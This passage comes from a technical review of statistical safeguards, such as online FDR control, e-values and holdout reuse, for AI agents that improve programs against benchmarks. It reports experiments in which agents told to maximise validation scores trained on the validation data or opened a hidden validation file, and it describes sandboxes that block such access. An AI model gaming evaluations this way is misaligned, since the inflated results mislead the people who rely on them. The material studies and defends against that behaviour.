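Designers who prefer p-values can sometimes keep LORD++ or SAFFRON. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (Fisher, 2022), mentioned earlier, extends their FDR guarantee to p-values whose dependence is both positive and local. Each p-value must still be valid given the information used to set its level, which Fisher notes is a demanding requirement.

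Suppose the p-value for a useless change falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time overall. For the p-value to be valid, this chance must not exceed 5%, whatever the earlier results were. Since the chances average 5% across all possible earlier results, none of them can be lower either. The p-value must therefore be independent of the information used to set its significance level, unless the test is weaker than it could have been.

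A shared baseline violates this condition. Its measurement error affects every comparison, so the first result helps predict the second p-value. An agent can avoid this problem by not using the first result to set the significance level for the second test. For example, it could fix the levels for ten tests in advance, compare ten changes with one measurement of the baseline, and then measure the baseline again on new data for the next ten. It can use results from the first batch to set the levels for the second.

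Experiments in a batch share a baseline, so their results are positively dependent, which Fisher's theorem allows. The theorem also covers some stopping rules that depend on the results, such as ending the run after a set number of discoveries.

LORD++ handled correlated results better than SAFFRON in both Robertson and Wason's simulations and the simulations in *e-GAI*. In the *e-GAI* simulations, SAFFRON's FDR rose far above the target.

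### Setting a level while other tests are running

Rules for parallel tests work in a similar way. Xu and Ramdas describe LORD*, a version of LORD by Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan that gives each test a conflict set. The set contains the earlier tests that might be related to the new one because they share data with it or have not finished. The new test gets no reward from discoveries in its conflict set.

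When eight experiments run at once on separate data, each one's conflict set contains only the other seven, and the rewards arrive slightly late. But if every test shares one baseline measurement, all the tests conflict with one another, no reward ever counts, and the rule has only its initial wealth to use. In simulations by Xu and Ramdas with 1,000 tests, e-LOND became more powerful than LORD* once each test was related to at least the previous 150 to 250 tests, depending on effect size.

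e-LOND needs no conflict sets. The harness can set a test's level when it starts, using the discoveries made by then. If the test later succeeds, the final count is still at least one higher than that number, so the proof goes through unchanged. In one of their simulations, Xu and Ramdas even let a running test's threshold fall when earlier tests made discoveries.

If the agent uses results from other experiments to decide when to stop an experiment, the bets in that experiment must be fair given those results as well. They may not be if two tests use the same questions and one runs ahead, because the agent then knows something about the questions the slower test has yet to see. It could stop the slower test just before a losing streak. Running both tests on each question at the same time removes that advantage.

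### Continuous product tests

Web companies ran overlapping experiments long before research agents existed, and generative AI now lets them create new versions faster than they can test them. *Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a single experiment that never has to end. Experimenters can add new treatments, such as headlines, at any time and drop weak ones, and all the treatments share a control group.

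Whenever the set of treatments changes, a new stage begins, and the software again assigns arriving users at random. It compares each treatment only with control users from the same stages, so a busy holiday week does not favour whichever treatment was running then. Each user who sees the treatment or the control counts as one round of betting, and the software sets the stake from earlier results in that stage. The software fixes a treatment's e-LOND level when the treatment joins. When the treatment's winnings reach the threshold, it becomes a discovery and leaves the experiment.

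The guarantee requires random assignment, outcomes with known limits (such as click or no click) and decisions that use only past data. It also assumes that all users come from the same population, which is doubtful over many months.

Sandoval and colleagues tested the design on simulated traffic based on headline experiments that the website Upworthy ran from 2013 to 2015. The data covered 18 months and averaged 634 treatments a month. The design kept the FDR below its 5% target and found about 1,900 real effects, within 30% of the number found by a method given the true effects. Versions that didn't correct for multiple tests had an FDR roughly ten times as high.

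e-LOND's reward for earlier discoveries added only 12% to the number of real effects found. With about 100 discoveries a month, it raised the later levels as much as a hundredfold, but because winnings grow exponentially, a threshold 100 times lower saves much less data than it might seem.

Lindon wants to use similar tools to supervise coding agents at Netflix. Netflix first releases new software to a small random group of devices, called a canary test, and withdraws it if performance gets worse. When a test fails, an agent could read the changed code, guess the cause, edit the code and launch another canary test, repeating this until the problem is gone.

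Lindon proposes e-processes for stopping each test quickly, an online FDR rule for the agent's growing list of conclusions, and e-BH for the hundreds of metrics within one test. E-BH is a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values that allows any dependence among them. With 200 metrics and a 5% target, e-BH can flag ten metrics if each has an e-value of at least 200/(0.05 × 10) = 400, while a metric flagged on its own would need 4,000.

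The article argues for online FDR control but reports no results from using it. In a canary test, where a discovery is usually a fault, controlling the FDR limits false alarms, but the stricter threshold leaves faulty software running longer before anyone notices. The article does not resolve this trade-off. A company may reasonably accept more false alarms at this stage and reserve strict FDR control for the agent's conclusions about causes.

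### Several experiments on one hypothesis

Many scientific hypotheses are too broad for a single test. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that breaks them into smaller ones. To test the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling molecule, one agent proposes something that should be true if the gene has no such role. This agent sees the names of the available tables and columns but none of the data. A language model then checks that the proposal is relevant, and a second agent writes the code, runs the test and reports a p-value.

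POPPER converts each p-value to an e-value with the formula 1/(2√p) and multiplies the results. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10, which corresponds to a 10% error rate, and otherwise tries another test until it reaches a limit of three or five. This is its record for ZAP70:

| Round | What the test looked for | p-value | Factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between ZAP70 and proteins in the Interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
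| 2 | Activity of ZAP70 that varies with the pathway's genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Genetic variants that affect both ZAP70 and the pathway | None | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Rare ZAP70 variants linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The third test produced no p-value. Huang and colleagues don't list a factor for it, but their final product of 30.78 fits only if they counted the failure as a p-value of 1. Penalizing the failure is sensible, since an agent could otherwise abandon unpromising tests without consequence.

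The error guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, so is the null hypothesis of every smaller test.
- Each e-value is valid given the data already used, and the agents' training did not depend on the data.
- The decision to stop uses only the data seen so far.

Huang and colleagues measured the error rate by shuffling the columns of their datasets so that no real relationships remained. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model now long out of date, POPPER accepted 10.3% of the false hypotheses on a benchmark covering six fields, and 8.2% and 8.5% on two sets of gene hypotheses. It detected 58% to 64% of the true ones. An older method of combining p-values, which assumes independent tests and no early stopping, had error rates of 17% to 31%.

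The first assumption mattered most. Without the relevance check, the error rate on the gene hypotheses rose to 30% or more. Replacing Sonnet with the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5 raised the error rate to 78% on one of the gene sets, although the mathematics was the same. Even with Sonnet, human raters judged that only 77% of a sample of proposed tests followed strongly enough from the main hypothesis, while the automatic checker passed 85%.

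Error rates on real data could be higher than these figures, because shuffling destroys the genuine but irrelevant relationships that might produce false support in a badly chosen test. The second assumption is also doubtful for famous public datasets, because a language model may have read papers describing the data. Two tests on the same table may not provide separate evidence, and if they don't, multiplying their e-values overstates their combined strength.

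Nine biostatisticians and computational biologists worked on the same kind of gene hypotheses. Their error rate and power did not differ significantly from POPPER's, though the sample was small. POPPER was almost ten times as fast and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

POPPER limits the error for one hypothesis at a time. If an agent used it on 1,000 false hypotheses, about 100 could pass. Huang and colleagues leave FDR control to future work, but POPPER's final product is an e-value, so a pipeline can feed it directly to e-LOND. With a 10% target and the spending sequence above, the first hypothesis would need a product of 20 instead of 10, and the tenth would need 1,100 if none had passed before it. ZAP70's 30.8 would be enough only if it were tested first, or if it were tested second and the first hypothesis had passed, which would lower the threshold to 30.

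## Testing many changes on the same evaluation set

The procedures described so far all need evidence that is valid given what the agent already knows. Fresh data for every test would meet this requirement, but most agents that improve programs have a single benchmark. They run every change on it and use the scores to decide what to try next. Each new change then depends partly on the data that will test it, so an ordinary p-value or e-value for it is no longer valid. Statisticians study this problem under the name adaptive data analysis.

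### Three ways a useless change can pass

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three sources of false promotions:

- Selection within a round: the agent tries several changes at once and picks the one with the best score, which is often the luckiest.
- Repeated testing: over many rounds, some useless change eventually passes by chance.
- Adaptive dependence: the agent designs later changes using earlier results on the same evaluation set.

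Selection and repeated testing would cause errors even with fresh data, and a correction that counts every candidate accounts for both. Adaptive dependence arises only when the agent reuses data, and correcting for the number of tests does not fix it.

Suppose an agent tries 100 small changes, none of which affects a program's true accuracy, so their measured gains are independent noise. About 50 of the gains are above zero, by an average of 0.8 standard errors, and none of these is impressive alone. The agent then combines those 50 changes into one candidate. If their measured gains add up, the total is 50 × 0.8 = 40 times the standard error of a single change. The standard error of a sum of 50 independent gains is only √50, or about 7.1, times that of one. The combined gain is therefore about 5.6 of its own standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about one in 100 million.

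The ledger correctly lists 101 tests. Bonferroni's correction would require a p-value below about 0.0005, and LORD's default level after 100 failures is about 0.000002. The combined change easily passes both, although it is useless and its gain would disappear on new data. Online FDR procedures assume that a useless change is unlikely to pass, regardless of what the agent has seen before, but this one was almost certain to pass.

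### Fresh data for every test

The simplest remedy is to divide the evaluation data into disjoint splits and use each one for a single round. Every test is then valid given the earlier rounds, and the online procedures work as described. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for agents that edit their own prompts, tools and code, which likewise depends on refreshing the reference data after each adopted change.

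Disjoint splits leave each test with a much smaller sample. Sun and colleagues ran experiments of 200 rounds with a pool of 60,000 labelled examples, so disjoint splits would have given each round 300 examples. If the old and new versions disagree on a tenth of the examples, a test at the 0.05 level on 300 examples has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 4.5 points. A test on the whole pool has the same chance of detecting a gain of 0.3 points at the 0.05 level, or 0.7 points at a level of one in a million. A method that makes reuse valid by lowering the test level can therefore lose far less power than splitting the data.

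Screening on development data, as described earlier, leaves more examples for each formal test because only the most promising ideas need a fresh split. With 20 formal tests instead of 200, each gets 3,000 examples and can detect a gain of about 1.4 points.

### Limiting what the agent learns

Other remedies keep a single evaluation set but restrict what the agent learns from it.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces the reusable holdout. The agent asks for averages, such as a program's accuracy, and the Thresholdout algorithm calculates each one on both a training set and a hidden holdout set. If the two results roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from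 a budget. Thresholdout stops answering when the budget runs out.

Because of the noise, the answers hardly depend on any single holdout example, so the agent can learn little about the data's quirks. This protection weakens as the budget grows and strengthens with more noise or a larger holdout. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) reports that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size.

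Thresholdout is awkward for a research agent for two reasons. Models usually score much better on examples they trained on, so the training and holdout results would nearly always differ and the agent would soon use up Thresholdout's budget. A designer should therefore use development data that no model trains on instead of the training set. Thresholdout also returns accuracy estimates, not p-values, so its results cannot go directly into an error budget.

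Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder algorithm for machine learning competitions in 2015. It records the best score so far and releases a new, rounded score only when a submission clearly improves on it. For most submissions, competitors therefore learn only that they did not clearly improve on the best score.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) go further and tell the agent only whether each model beat the previous best, so we can count everything the agent could have learned. Suppose it submits up to 50 models, at most seven of which set a record, and the evaluation set has 5,000 examples. The first model always sets a record, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 submissions. A Bonferroni correction over all these possibilities gives the seventh record-holder's accuracy a margin of error of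 4.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for the first.

The margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of possible histories, so fourteen million histories only double it. If the agent saw every score to the nearest 0.1 point, there would be around 1,000^49 possible histories, and by the same argument the margin would be more than 18 points.

| Remedy | What the agent learns | Main cost |
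|---|---|---|
| Disjoint splits | Full results, on data that no later test uses | Each test gets a small share of the data |
| Reusable holdout | Noisy results, mainly where the other data were misleading | A limited number of corrections |
| Ladder | A rounded score after each clear improvement | Small improvements go unnoticed |
| Yes-or-no feedback | Whether each change passed | The agent cannot recognise a near miss |

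### How REUSE counts possible histories

Sun and colleagues apply the same kind of counting to promotions. Their system, REUSE, controls the FWER over a whole run, so with a probability of at least 95% every change it promotes is a real improvement. The guarantee has two assumptions:

- The evaluation set is a random sample of the tasks that matter, drawn independently of the starting program, the development data and any randomness in the search.
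- The agent learns about the evaluation set only through promotion decisions. It never sees a score, a p-value or the result on a single question.

The first assumption fails if a public benchmark appeared in the model's training data, and the second fails if the agent can read the harness's logs. If both assumptions hold, the agent can use any search strategy.

The agent's next candidate depends on the evaluation set only through the history of earlier decisions, such as "rejected, promoted, rejected". For any given history, the designer could in principle work out the candidate without looking at the evaluation set, so an ordinary test of that candidate is valid. The actual run must follow one of the possible histories, so a correction for the tests in all of them also covers the actual run.

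At round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, the number of possible histories is

C(t − 1, p) × K^p,

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p promotion rounds from the t − 1 earlier ones. REUSE gives each candidate an error budget of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)].

The factor t(t + 1) spreads the total budget α over the rounds, and (p + 1)(p + 2) spreads it over the possible numbers of promotions. The remaining factors divide it among the possible histories and the current K candidates.

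At round 10, after two promotions and with one candidate, there are C(9, 2) = 36 possible histories. With α = 0.05, the budget is

0.05 / (10 × 11 × 3 × 4 × 36) = 0.00000105,

or about one in a million. REUSE spends half of this on the decision to promote and the other half on a lower bound for the size of the gain. The p-value must therefore be at most 0.00000053. If the two versions disagree on 21 questions, the new version has to win all 21, since the chance of that for a useless change is 1/2^21, or 0.00000048. Winning 20 out of 20 would not be enough.

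When the versions disagree on more questions, the new version can lose some of them and still pass. On an evaluation set of 1,000 questions where the versions disagree on 200, it needs at least 135 wins, a net gain of 7 points. A single test at 0.05 would require a net gain of only 2.6 points.

The next table shows how the requirement grows when each round has one candidate. The last column shows how much data is needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, relative to a single one-sided test at 0.05.

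| Round | Earlier promotions | Wins needed if there are no losses | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 0 | 14 | 3.3 times |
| 10 | 2 | 21 | 5.3 times |
| 100 | 2 | 35 | 8.7 times |
| 100 | 10 | 70 | 17 times |

Promotions make the test much stricter because each one multiplies the number of possible histories. Under LORD, by contrast, each discovery makes later tests less strict.

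Sun and colleagues prove that this strictness is partly unavoidable. Even an agent that sees only promotion decisions can collect lucky changes and combine them, as in the earlier example. For a broad class of rules, a false promotion becomes almost certain if, as promotions accumulate, the required evidence grows much more slowly than it does in REUSE. The proof uses scores that are not simply pass or fail, so it does not rule out a more lenient rule for pass-or-fail benchmarks.

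### What false promotions cost in a real search

The experiments used Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a small 2024 language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to a classifier's settings. Every method had 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 with 10,000. A promotion counted as false if the new version did no better than the old one on 50,000 other examples.

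| Rule | Evaluation set | Final gain (points) | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best score | 2,000 | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Test each change at 0.05 | 2,000 | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Bonferroni | 2,000 | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Keep the best score | 10,000 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| Test each change at 0.05 | 10,000 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
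| Bonferroni | 10,000 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

With the smaller evaluation set, 19% of the promotions made by keeping the best score were false, but the final classifiers were as good as REUSE's. False promotions did little harm here, probably because the program had only 11 settings and a later change could overwrite a bad one. The most harmful promotion lost 0.9 points. Someone who only wanted a good classifier would have had little reason to use REUSE.

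False discoveries do more harm if the individual changes matter. A report on what improves this classifier would be wrong about almost one in five promoted changes. If each accepted change adds code to a program, the code from useless changes would also stay.

Most of the filtering happened before REUSE tested a candidate on the evaluation set, so its lack of false promotions is less impressive than it looks. A candidate first had to do clearly better than the current version on 20,000 development examples. In a later set of ten runs with the default settings, REUSE used the evaluation set only about four times per run. Another version, in which the agent tested a candidate on the evaluation set every round, also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it promoted only one change per run instead of 3.2.

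REUSE's final gain with the smaller evaluation set also depended on a few exceptional runs. Four of its 30 runs gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, and the other 26 averaged 6.5. No run of any other method gained more than 7.4. The exceptional runs may be due to REUSE's search method rather than the statistical test, because its agent could build up a draft on the development data before submitting it.

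The agent using Bonferroni's correction also made no false promotions, even though it saw every score and the correction ignores adaptive dependence. The experiment therefore shows that a strict test prevents false promotions, but not that the extra correction for possible histories was necessary. The extra correction matters most when an agent learns to exploit its evaluation set, which this small model may not have done.

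### PACE and the case against online correction

PACE instead tests each change separately and does not correct for the length of the run. It runs the old and new versions on the same questions and applies the half-stake betting test described earlier, starting afresh for each change. If the bets are fair, a useless change has at most a 5% chance of passing.

ZayxShawn tested this with a prompt containing one harmful instruction, so that removing it was a large, known improvement. Each model had five runs. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PACE promoted only that removal and gained an average of 74 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4. Keeping every change that scored higher gained an average of 54 points, with a standard deviation of 30, and 30% of the promotions were false. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods gained 57 points, but PACE needed about 18% fewer evaluations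 because it stopped as soon as the answer was clear. When the known improvement was worth only 18 points, PACE gained 14.

ZayxShawn also tried an online FDR rule with a decaying memory and found it "unnecessary and, worse, over-conservative". At a target of 1%, the rule missed the large improvement. With 20 evaluation problems instead of 40, it gained 41 points on average, compared with 58 for PACE.

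These results are weak evidence against online FDR control in general. ZayxShawn tested one rule on at most 80 problems, where even a large improvement may not produce enough disagreements to pass a strict significance level. In the runs with no large improvement to find, PACE promoted one change across three runs with each of the two smaller models, and both changes appeared useless when tested on fresh problems. The online FDR rule promoted no changes in those runs.

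PACE also has no guarantee for the whole run, as ZayxShawn acknowledges. Even the 5% limit for one change assumes fair bets, and the bets stop being fair once earlier results on the same problems have shaped the change. The 50 combined changes in the earlier example would pass PACE easily.

Sun and colleagues' rule, which tests each change at 0.05, resembles PACE but uses a fixed number of examples instead of betting. It made only four false promotions in 30 runs with the smaller evaluation set and three with the larger one, although it tested up to 1,600 candidates per run and could have made dozens in each. This is probably because most candidates were clearly worse than the current version. ZayxShawn is therefore right that testing each change can remove most false promotions without further correction. But 10% to 13% of the runs still had at least one, and an agent that proposed more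 plausible but useless changes would make more.

### Error budgets for the whole run

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) offers some evidence that online FDR control need not be too cautious. Its system, TRUST, sets test levels with a version of e-LORD. Before each test, a language model reads the history of the run and gives promising changes a larger share of the error budget. A bad judgement wastes some of the budget but does not break the guarantee.

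TRUST also accounts for data reuse by setting a higher threshold whenever it draws a question that an earlier test has already used. The designer has to assume a limit on how much reuse can inflate a useless change's score, and the FDR guarantee fails if the true inflation exceeds that limit. The experiments allowed for 2 percentage points of inflation. Without this allowance, the share of promotions that brought no improvement rose from 10% to 23% in one setting.

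Gao and colleagues compared the methods on three benchmarks with two current models, using 200 validation examples and five runs of 30 rounds in each setting. TRUST finished with a higher score than PACE in all six settings, by an average of 2.4 points. On average, 2.8% of the changes TRUST promoted brought no improvement, compared with 46% when every change that scored higher was kept.

However, TRUST had a much easier standard. It aimed to exclude only changes that lose at least 10 points and allowed 30% of its promotions to be such changes, whereas PACE required evidence of an improvement at the 0.05 level. TRUST's advantage may come from this leniency and not from the online procedure.

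In the same experiments, the harm from false promotions varied by task. Keeping every change that scored higher ended 7 points behind TRUST in one setting but almost 5 points ahead in another. This approach was also unstable. In one setting, the average run fell 8.5 points from a peak to a later low.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter approach. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. The paper's system, SGM, replaces the proof with a statistical test. It controls the FWER through alpha-spending, which sets the significance level for test k to, for example, 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. It also uses separate data for developing changes, confirming them and auditing the final result.

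The guarantee requires valid confirmation data for each test. In a demonstration on image classification, SGM ran two tests, each on 25,000 images drawn at random, with replacement, from the same pool of about 50,000. New random draws make a test valid for accuracy on that pool, whatever the agent has learned from earlier draws, but not for accuracy on new images, because a change can raise accuracy on the pool by exploiting its quirks. SGM promoted a change worth 11.9 points and then rejected one that had gained 0.4 points on the development data but nothing in the confirmation test.

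Wu and colleagues also found that SGM, which controls errors over the whole run, ended with lower performance and used more data than an uncorrected test at 0.05 in all four simulated settings. At least one false promotion occurred in no more than 0.2% of runs with SGM and in 3% to 4% with the uncorrected test. Nearly all the false promotions it prevented were of changes that had no effect, not harmful ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, one version of SGM promoted nothing and another promoted only three changes in all.

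*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a larger system that builds on SGM and counts each modification against a fixed error budget. With two strong models, SEA solved four or five more of 52 coding tasks than a control version, though each result comes from a single run. The coding runs left out the test for changes to the agent's own prompts and tools because it took too long, so they don't show how well that test prevents false promotions.

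### How much research agents overfit in practice

The worst case arises only if an agent learns the quirks of its evaluation set, and this seems to happen surprisingly little in ordinary machine learning research. Bertran and colleagues cite two 2019 studies. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks and found that accuracy dropped, but most improvements on the old tests carried over. Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in more than 100 Kaggle competitions, where entrants can check their scores repeatedly on a public leaderboard.

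Bertran and colleagues looked for the same pattern in agents based on Claude Opus, using eight tasks ranging from image classification to training a language model. One agent explored each task for up to several hundred rounds and saw the validation score of every model it trained. Another agent then summarised the best strategy so far in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent received only this summary and the training data and tried to match the result. Such a short summary can hold little information about the quirks of thousands of validation examples, so if the fresh agent succeeds, the strategy probably works beyond those examples.

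The fresh agents succeeded for 38 of 41 strategies, coming within 5% of the original score or beating it. With an empty summary, they matched only the first models the explorer had trained. In one example, a recipe for training a language model involved about 30 choices, yet a 16-token summary of it still worked. Performance dropped sharply when the summary was cut to 8 tokens.

The explorers also did at least as well on all eight tasks when they learned only whether each model beat the previous best, apparently because the useful differences between strategies were large enough to detect without scores. Hiding the scores, as REUSE does, may therefore hurt an agent's performance very little.

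These experiments have limits. Even 32 tokens can in theory carry a lot of information, so with 5,000 validation examples the formal guarantee allows an error of almost 20 points. The models may also have seen some of the public datasets during training. Most validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, far more than the 40 problems in the PACE experiments.

A final score can be roughly accurate even when some of the promoted changes are not real improvements. In the Covertype runs with the smaller evaluation set, keeping the best of up to 1,600 candidates overstated the final gain by only 0.4 points, although almost a fifth of the promotions were false. A large evaluation set may therefore be enough for an agent that only delivers a final program. An agent that reports each change as a finding also needs a correction or fresh data.

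Agents can still overfit badly if someone encourages them. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Many of these agents trained on the examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate held-out data. Fresh agents given a 128-token summary failed to reproduce any of those 38 scores, and also failed on six of the other 64. A pipeline could run the same check before an important promotion and treat a failed reproduction as a reason to investigate.

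## Enforcing the budget in software

An agent can accidentally break the rules of its error budget by forgetting to count a test against it, switching to a different statistical test, or opening the evaluation data while fixing a bug. Because rules in a prompt work only while the agent follows them, a dependable pipeline makes these violations impossible.

Karen Sargsyan built such a pipeline and described it in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (November 2025, since revised), which is the source of the wine classifier example.

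### A program that cannot skip the account

The core of the system is a small language inside Haskell, a programming language whose compiler checks the type of every expression before anything runs. Experiments are programs of a type called Research. Each one carries a record of the alpha-wealth, the positions of earlier discoveries and the number of the current test. The function that calculates the next test level receives only this record. A program can test a hypothesis only through an operation that also updates the record. The compiler therefore rejects any program that skips the update or sets a level using a p-value that doesn't exist yet.

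The types protect only the accounting. A language model still writes the code for each experiment, so a second layer limits what that code can do. The designer declares how to divide the data and which statistical test to use, and the system generates a harness from these declarations. The model fills in functions that build the baseline and the improved version. The harness chooses the data those functions receive and calculates the p-value itself, using the permutation test whose error rate Sargsyan measured at 4.9%.

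The third layer is a sandbox in which the directory holding the validation data does not exist. Sargsyan tested it by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write about 50 programs for each of two prompts and two datasets. Both prompts gave the exact location of the validation file. One had ordinary instructions, and the other rewarded only validation accuracy and told the model to load any validation data it could find. Sargsyan ran every program twice and used the operating system's log to check whether it opened the file.

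| Prompt | Opened the file without the sandbox | Opened the file inside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Told to find the data | 100% | 0% |

The sandbox cannot hide data that the model can get elsewhere. The wine dataset comes with a popular software library, so a program could load a copy without reading the file. None of the programs did this, probably because the file was easier to reach. A model may also remember a public dataset from its training. Private or newly made evaluation data avoid both problems.

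### What the machine-checked proof covers

Sargsyan also used Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to write a proof about LORD, and believes it is the first machine-checked proof for an online FDR procedure. The proof depends on four conditions, which the software must guarantee.

| Condition | How the system meets it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The p-values of useless changes are valid | The harness runs a permutation test on held-out data | Assumed, with support from an experiment |
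| Each level depends only on the past | The level function has no access to later results | Enforced by construction |
| The p-value of a useless change is independent of earlier decisions | Each hypothesis has its own held-out data, fixed before testing starts | Enforced by construction |
| The levels never exceed the budget | Proofs about the LORD formula | Proved |

The system's main theorem limits the FDR only when the significance levels add up to no more than a fixed amount, so it does not cover the rewards for discoveries. A second theorem includes the rewards but controls only the marginal FDR. A third controls the FDR if the levels do not depend on earlier discoveries. For LORD as the system runs it, FDR control still depends on Javanmard and Montanari's pen-and-paper proof. That proof requires independence, which an agent can violate by following up its own discoveries, so it is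 safer to claim control of only the marginal FDR.

The Lean proof has two smaller gaps. It assumes that the p-values of useless changes are exactly uniform, but a permutation test can produce slightly conservative ones. It also covers only runs with a number of tests fixed in advance, such as 2,000, and not runs that stop once the agent has made enough discoveries.

### A rounding error in the budget

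The Lean proof uses exact numbers, but computers round. Sargsyan checked the arithmetic with SPARK, a version of the Ada language for software that must not fail, and found that rounding can break the budget.

Suppose the spending sequence has two terms that add up to one, and the first test fails. The second level should then equal the remaining wealth exactly. In one example, the computed level was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ too high. An overspend this small has no practical effect on the number of false discoveries, but the budget proof no longer applies to the running program.

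Sargsyan proved that either of two remedies works: the software can cap each level at the remaining wealth, which covers any spending sequence, or the designer can leave part of the starting wealth unallocated. For runs of up to 10,000 tests, leaving about 0.00036 unallocated is enough. The standard sequence allocates 38% of the wealth over 10,000 tests, so with a starting wealth of 0.005 it leaves 0.0031, more than eight times the requirement. The verified arithmetic matched the Haskell program exactly on 200,000 simulated tests, but the experiments ran on the Haskell program.

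### Results and lost power

Sargsyan simulated 100 runs of 2,000 tests, in which 10% of the effects were real. Testing everything at 0.05 produced an FDR of 41%. LORD, with a target FDR of 5% and a starting wealth of 0.005, produced an FDR of 1.1%.

An FDR so far below the target means that the procedure could have made more discoveries and still met the target. LORD found 29% of the real effects, or about 58 of the 200, while the fixed level of 0.05 found 64%. In this simulation, a fixed level of about 0.0024 would have found about 81 real effects with an FDR close to 5%. Nobody could have known that level beforehand, but the comparison shows that LORD's caution led it to miss about 23 more real effects than necessary.

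Most of the unused budget was reserved for tests that were never run. The standard sequence allocates only about 30% of a reward to the next 1,000 tests. Rescaling the sequence to sum to one over the planned 2,000 tests would have raised the power to roughly 36%, with an FDR of about 4%.

In the earlier case study on the wine data, the accounting worked correctly throughout, but the invalid t-test still let three changes pass. In the larger case study, the three real improvements had p-values between 0.00005 and 0.0008, and the significance level rose from 0.0007 to 0.0020 after the last of these discoveries.

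These are small demonstrations with five hypotheses each. Sargsyan tested the sandbox separately and has not yet built it into the main system. An agent could still choose a weak baseline, and the system handles only one test at a time.

### One account for many agents

When several agents work on one project, their tests should draw on a single account. Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2018), in *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses*, developed the version of LORD for overlapping tests mentioned earlier. For tests on separate data, the account sets a level when a test starts, counts the test as a failure until it finishes, and keeps

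(sum of the levels of all tests started) / max(discoveries among finished tests, 1) ≤ α.

Ignoring the running tests and applying ordinary LORD to the finished ones can allow too many false discoveries. Suppose 1,000 agents start their first tests at the same moment. Since no test has finished, every agent receives LORD's first level, which is 0.0013 with a starting wealth of 0.025. If all the ideas are useless, about 1.3 of them will pass on average, and the chance of at least one false discovery is 74%. If the agents share one account instead, the levels for their 1,000 tests add up to less than 0.01. In a simulation by Zrnic and colleagues, ignoring the running tests kept the FDR within its 5% target only when at least 40% of the tested effects were real.

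The account could instead set each level when the test finishes. Zrnic and colleagues accept this if no test needs its level earlier, but many tests that can stop early do. It would also let an agent abandon a test that was going badly before paying for it. Reserving the level at the start solves both problems:

1. The agent submits a frozen package with its code, data version and analysis plan.
2. The account calculates a level from the finished tests and records the reservation. It handles one request at a time, so two agents can't spend the same wealth.
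3. The harness runs the test and stores the result under the reservation's number.
4. If the result is a discovery, its reward becomes available to tests that start later.

Zrnic and colleagues also argue that teams controlling the marginal FDR separately can pool their discoveries afterwards and keep the guarantee. Strictly, this holds only if every team is certain to make at least one discovery. Otherwise each team adds its own allowance for error to the total, as in the earlier example of 1,000 sub-agents.

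*Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) presents PROMOTE, a shared account for agents that search for trading rules. PROMOTE gives each new rule a share of a lifetime budget and never returns that share to the budget. To control the family-wise error rate (FWER) at a target α, it requires a rule with share π to reach an e-value of 1/(α × π). With a 5% target and 24 equal shares, each rule needs an e-value of 480.

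One test simulated 3,000 research programmes in which an agent watched streams of pure noise and registered those that had recently done best. The agent registered about ten streams per programme, and only data from after registration counted as evidence. At least one stream passed in 1.8% of programmes. When every stream had its own 5% budget, this happened in 18.4% of programmes, and with repeated uncorrected tests, in 93%.

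The strict standard makes PROMOTE slow. In simulations with a real trading advantage worth about 14% a year, it detected the advantage 70% of the time, typically after 2,327 trading days, or about nine years. An account with rewards is usually more practical for research leads.

### Crashes, copies and restarts

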